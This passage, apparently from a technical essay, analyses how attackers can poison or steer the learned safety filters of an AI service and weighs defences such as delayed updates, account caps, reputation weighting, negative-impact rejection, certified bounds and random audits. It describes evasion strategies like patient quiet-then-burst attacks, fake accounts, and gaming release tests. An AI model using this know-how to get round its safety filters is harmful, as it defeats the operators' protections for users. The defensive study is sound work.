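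Waiting also slows learning from honest traffic. The simplest delayed learner runs $D$ copies of an algorithm in rotation, which can multiply its regret by $D$. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this increase by planning tests in batches, so that in security games the delay adds a fixed amount to the regret instead of multiplying it. An operator who doesn't know the discount factor can run several copies with longer and longer delays, though this increases regret somewhat.

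The guarantee depends on the attacker being impatient. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 30-round delay only reduces the attacker's maximum gain from 100 points to 74, and reducing it to 0.42 would take a delay of about 540 rounds. Delay also doesn't stop the patient plan in the three-response game. An attacker with a discount factor of 0.9 would never stay quiet for 540 rounds. One who values all rounds equally would earn more against a delayed filter, as they would against one that updates infrequently.

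For a filter that learns once a day, a 30-round delay would leave a known jailbreak working for a month, while Anthropic says it can often respond within one to ten days. An operator could instead block a confirmed attack at once but wait a month before loosening the filter in response to quiet traffic. This would delay the updates most attackers want, since they want the filter to loosen. However, Haghtalab and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover such a mixed rule, and someone who wants more false positives could exploit the immediate blocking. Committing to a policy in advance, as in the security games, deters lies without any delay but requires a list of possible attackers.

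### Limiting the influence of one account

Under Kloft and Laskov's formula, an attacker with a small share of the data can never move the detector far, so capping each attacker's influence could make steering much harder. But an operator can only cap the influence of each account, and one attacker may have many accounts.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for knowledge bases that AI agents edit together, gives every new account a small minimum weight. The extra influence from fake accounts is then at most proportional to their number times that weight. If a new account counted for 1% of an established one, 1,000 fake accounts would have as much influence as ten established ones. According to the paper, enough fakes can still outweigh trusted users, and making new accounts wait before they gain weight does little to stop a patient attacker. It recommends adding other measures, such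 as rate limits. Caps on influence also limit honest people who contribute a lot, such as a security researcher who reports dozens of real jailbreaks.

Robust averaging limits how far any single value can shift the result. If nine people rate the harm in an answer as 2 and a tenth rates it as 100, the mean is 11.8 but the median is still 2. This works against a few extreme values, but not against Kloft and Laskov's attacker, who stays just inside the range that the detector accepts. It can also discard accurate reports, since the first reports of a new kind of attack may look like outliers.

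### Weighting flags by the flagger's record

A filter could instead give more weight to people whose past flags were right. *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm for this called Detective. Each day it chooses a few news stories for an expert to check, based on who flagged them, then uses the expert's verdicts to update its estimate of each user's accuracy.

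The simulation covered 100 days on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, with 25 new stories and five expert checks a day. Good users judged 90% of stories correctly and spammers 10%. Detective remained effective even when most users were spammers, partly because a user who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right. A version that trusted everyone equally got worse as the share of spammers grew.

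An algorithm has to use some of the expert's time to learn how accurate users are. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove this with an example of two users, one known to be slightly better than chance and the other either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that acts only on its best current estimates can follow the first user forever and never learn which kind the second is. Detective avoids this by drawing each user's accuracy at random from the values that the evidence still allows, so it sometimes tests users whose accuracy is still uncertain.

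The model assumes that a user's accuracy never changes, which a patient attacker can exploit. Suppose the operator starts with no opinion about a user, who then submits 98 correct flags. A standard Bayesian estimate puts their accuracy at 99%. If the next ten flags are all lies and reviewers catch every one, the estimate is still 90%. A long quiet period can outweigh later attacks for the same reason.

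How easily attackers can steer a filter also depends on who decides which flags were right. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, lets users rate each other's notes on misleading posts. Its algorithm estimates how helpful a note is after allowing for each rater's leniency and bias, and removes raters who often disagree with the final result. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked down helpful notes.

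The removal rule worked well while bad raters made up less than about 10% of the total. At about 12%, if they misbehaved consistently, it failed, and the system published only unhelpful notes. The bad raters didn't have to coordinate. Once there were enough of them, they shifted the consensus that the algorithm used to judge each rater's record, so it no longer identified them as bad. Detective can work even with a dishonest majority because its verdicts come from an expert outside the crowd.

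Because it required broad agreement, the algorithm failed to publish over 40% of helpful notes in simulations that matched the real pattern of ratings, even when all raters were honest. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that well-placed accounts can manipulate the algorithm despite this requirement by pretending to agree with people on the other side.

An operator must accept some damage before it can identify bad flaggers. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) studies a related problem, in which users repeatedly decide whether to deal with each other. Over $k$ interactions per user, its protocol limits the losses caused by each dishonest user to the order of $k^{2/3}$ times the largest payoff, even if most users are dishonest. The paper also proves that no protocol can get below the order of $k^{1/2}$, because honest users need that much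 experience to tell who is dishonest. For 1,000 interactions, these bounds are 100 and 32, before constant factors. Total losses still grow with the number of dishonest users, and the protocol assumes that the system can verify identities, so free accounts would undermine it too.

YouTube tried a version of this idea in 2016, when its Heroes program gave priority to reports from volunteers who had flagged accurately. *Cleaning Up the Streets* points out that flaggers often disagree with a platform about what it should remove. Scoring them against the platform's policy could drive away some of the most committed volunteers.

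### Rejecting examples that make the filter worse

An operator can also measure how training on an example affects the filter, regardless of who sent it. Nelson and colleagues tested this defence, which they call Reject On Negative Impact, against their dictionary attack on the SpamBayes spam filter. For each email they checked, they trained the filter on 20 emails with and without it, compared the errors on 50 other emails, and repeated this with five random samples. If the email made the results much worse, they left it out of the training data.

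In this small test, the method caught every attack email and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognized by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. The gap was this clear partly because the training sets were tiny, so a single email had a large effect.

The method failed against the focused attack, which aims to block one particular future message, because the test emails included nothing like that message and so didn't show the damage. A content filter would have the same problem if an attacker targeted a rare topic that the operator's trusted examples didn't cover. The method also takes five extra training runs for each email it tests, so an operator with a larger model would probably have to test examples in groups.

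Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack emails in the training data and adjusting the filter's thresholds to the new scores. The filter then never marked legitimate email as spam, but it classified almost all real spam as "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of that data.

### Proving a limit on adaptive poisoning

Tests like these cover only the attacks that someone thought to try. A *certificate* is a proven limit on the damage from any attack that meets certain assumptions. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) developed what they describe as the first general method for certifying a learner against attackers who watch every update and adapt to it.

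Let $\theta$ stand for the filter's current parameters, $\theta'$ for its parameters after the next update, and $\ell(\theta)$ for the harm it allows per round. The operator picks any function $\lambda$ of the parameters and finds the largest possible value of

$$\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta)$$

over all parameters and all examples the attacker could send. In the long run, the average harm per round cannot exceed this value.

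The function $\lambda$ is like a store of future harm that the attacker has built up. The expression adds the harm in this round to the expected change in the store. An attacker who gives up harm in early rounds to prepare a later attack first fills the store and then empties it, so the changes cancel out over many rounds, leaving only the average harm.

For example, suppose a learner estimates an average whose true value is 0, and each new data point moves the estimate $\theta$ a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards that point. The attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of the points, none of them above 1, and wants the estimate as high as possible, so the harm is $\theta$. With $\lambda(\theta) = \theta/\eta$, the expected change in the store is at most $\nu - \theta$, so that change plus the harm is at most $\nu$. An attacker with 5% of the data therefore can't push the average estimate above 0.05,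 whatever strategy they use. If their points may lie up to 1 above the current estimate, the same method gives a limit of $\nu/(1 - \nu)$, which is Kloft and Laskov's result.

Finding a good $\lambda$ is much harder for realistic learners. Bose and colleagues found one for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. They tested the classifiers on image datasets reduced to 30 features, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, and three kinds of attack did less damage than the certified limit. They also applied the method to simple models that score how helpful a language model's answers are, using public human ratings.

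The certificates can help an operator choose the learning rate and the strength of *regularization*, which keeps the parameters small. Settings that make the filter harder to poison can also make it less accurate on clean data, so Bose and colleagues choose settings that minimize a weighted sum of the ordinary error and the certified harm.

The method has not yet been extended to deep neural networks, so it would not cover most modern content filters. It also assumes that each example has the same fixed chance of coming from the attacker. An attacker who saves up examples and sends them all in one week breaks that assumption. The method limits average harm, but the damage on the worst day could still be much greater.

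### How much of the past to remember

Shortening a filter's memory makes it react sooner to attacks, but also lets a burst of traffic dominate its average. To compare two filters in the three-response game, suppose an attacker stays quiet for 900 rounds and then attacks in every round. One filter averages over all past rounds and the other over the last 90. Both start to restrict requests when attacks make up 10% of the rounds they average over, and block them at 40%.

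| | Remembers all rounds | Remembers the last 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks before the filter restricts | 100 | 9 |
| Attacks before it blocks | 600 | 36 |
| Attacker's earnings by then | 350 | 22.5 |
| Quiet rounds before it allows requests again | about 4,500 | about 80 |

The short memory removes most of the reward for waiting, but it also lets the attacker repeat the same burst about every 117 rounds. Repeating the burst earns about 0.19 points per round, slightly less than the 0.2 from attacking at the best fixed rate.

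But someone who wants the service to fail needs only 36 attacks to make this filter block everyone, compared with 600 for the other filter. This filter also makes more mistakes by chance. If 5% of rounds contain attacks, it should allow requests, but about 4% of 90-round windows will contain nine or more attacks, causing the filter to restrict requests.

A short memory also makes gradual poisoning easier. Kloft and Laskov showed this with a centroid detector, and found that choosing more carefully which old examples to forget doesn't solve the problem. Dropping one at random lets the attacker move the detector just as far on average as always giving new points a fixed weight. Dropping the old example most similar to the new one keeps the data varied, but it failed too. In tests on real web traffic, an attacker who controlled all the new data needed to send at most about 35% as many points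 as the detector had started with.

An operator could keep both kinds of record and ask a person to investigate when the two differ sharply. Algorithms with low swap regret don't need a fixed window, but they learn more slowly.

### What secrecy and randomness can protect

Keeping the update rule secret may slow attackers down, because they can't plan around a rule they don't know and outsiders can see only so much of a real filter. But an operator can't easily tell when secrecy has stopped working. Kloft and Laskov instead follow *Kerckhoffs's principle*, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. Bose and colleagues also assume an attacker who sees everything, because earlier research found that outsiders can sometimes work out a model's hidden parameters by querying it.

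It also keeps out people who might find weaknesses and report them. Truong and colleagues were able to find the 12% breaking point because X publishes its algorithm. Facebook and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm, but neither platform gives outsiders access to its code or data, so researchers can't check whether those versions fail at the same point.

In cryptography, the method is public and only the key is secret. The nearest equivalent for a filter would be to publish the update rule but choose at random which flags and conversations to check. Attackers could then know how the checks work but not predict which of their examples a reviewer will see. Adding random noise to the updates protects less, since it only slows an attacker down.

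### Checking what nobody flagged

Random checks are most useful where there are no flags. Missing flags can make a filter tolerate far more attacks than it should, as in the allow-or-block example. An operator can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of unflagged traffic and scaling up the attacks it finds, so that if reviewers read one unflagged request in 1,000, each attack they find counts as 1,000. An attacker can't avoid the sample by choosing attacks that no victim will report, although a well-disguised attack may still fool the reviewer.

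Sampling works well for common failures. If 1% of unflagged requests are attacks, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten. An operator who finds exactly ten can be fairly confident that the true rate is between 0.5% and 1.8%. But if only one request in 100,000 is an attack, a sample of that size will contain none 99% of the time, and the operator would have to review about 300,000 requests to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The operator can review a larger share of the requests where attacks are more likely, such as those the filter almost blocked, as long as it gives attacks found there less weight when estimating the overall rate.

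Reviewers can find false positives the same way, by also reading a sample of blocked requests. In both cases, the main drawback besides the labour is the loss of privacy, since people have to read conversations that nobody complained about. A second classifier could review some of the samples, but it might miss the same attacks as the first.

Audits can also supply new cases for the tests that a filter must pass before release. Those tests should compare each version with a fixed standard as well as with the previous version. If the tests only require that each weekly release's miss rate be no more than half a percentage point above the last one's, an attacker could raise the miss rate by 26 points in a year without any release failing.
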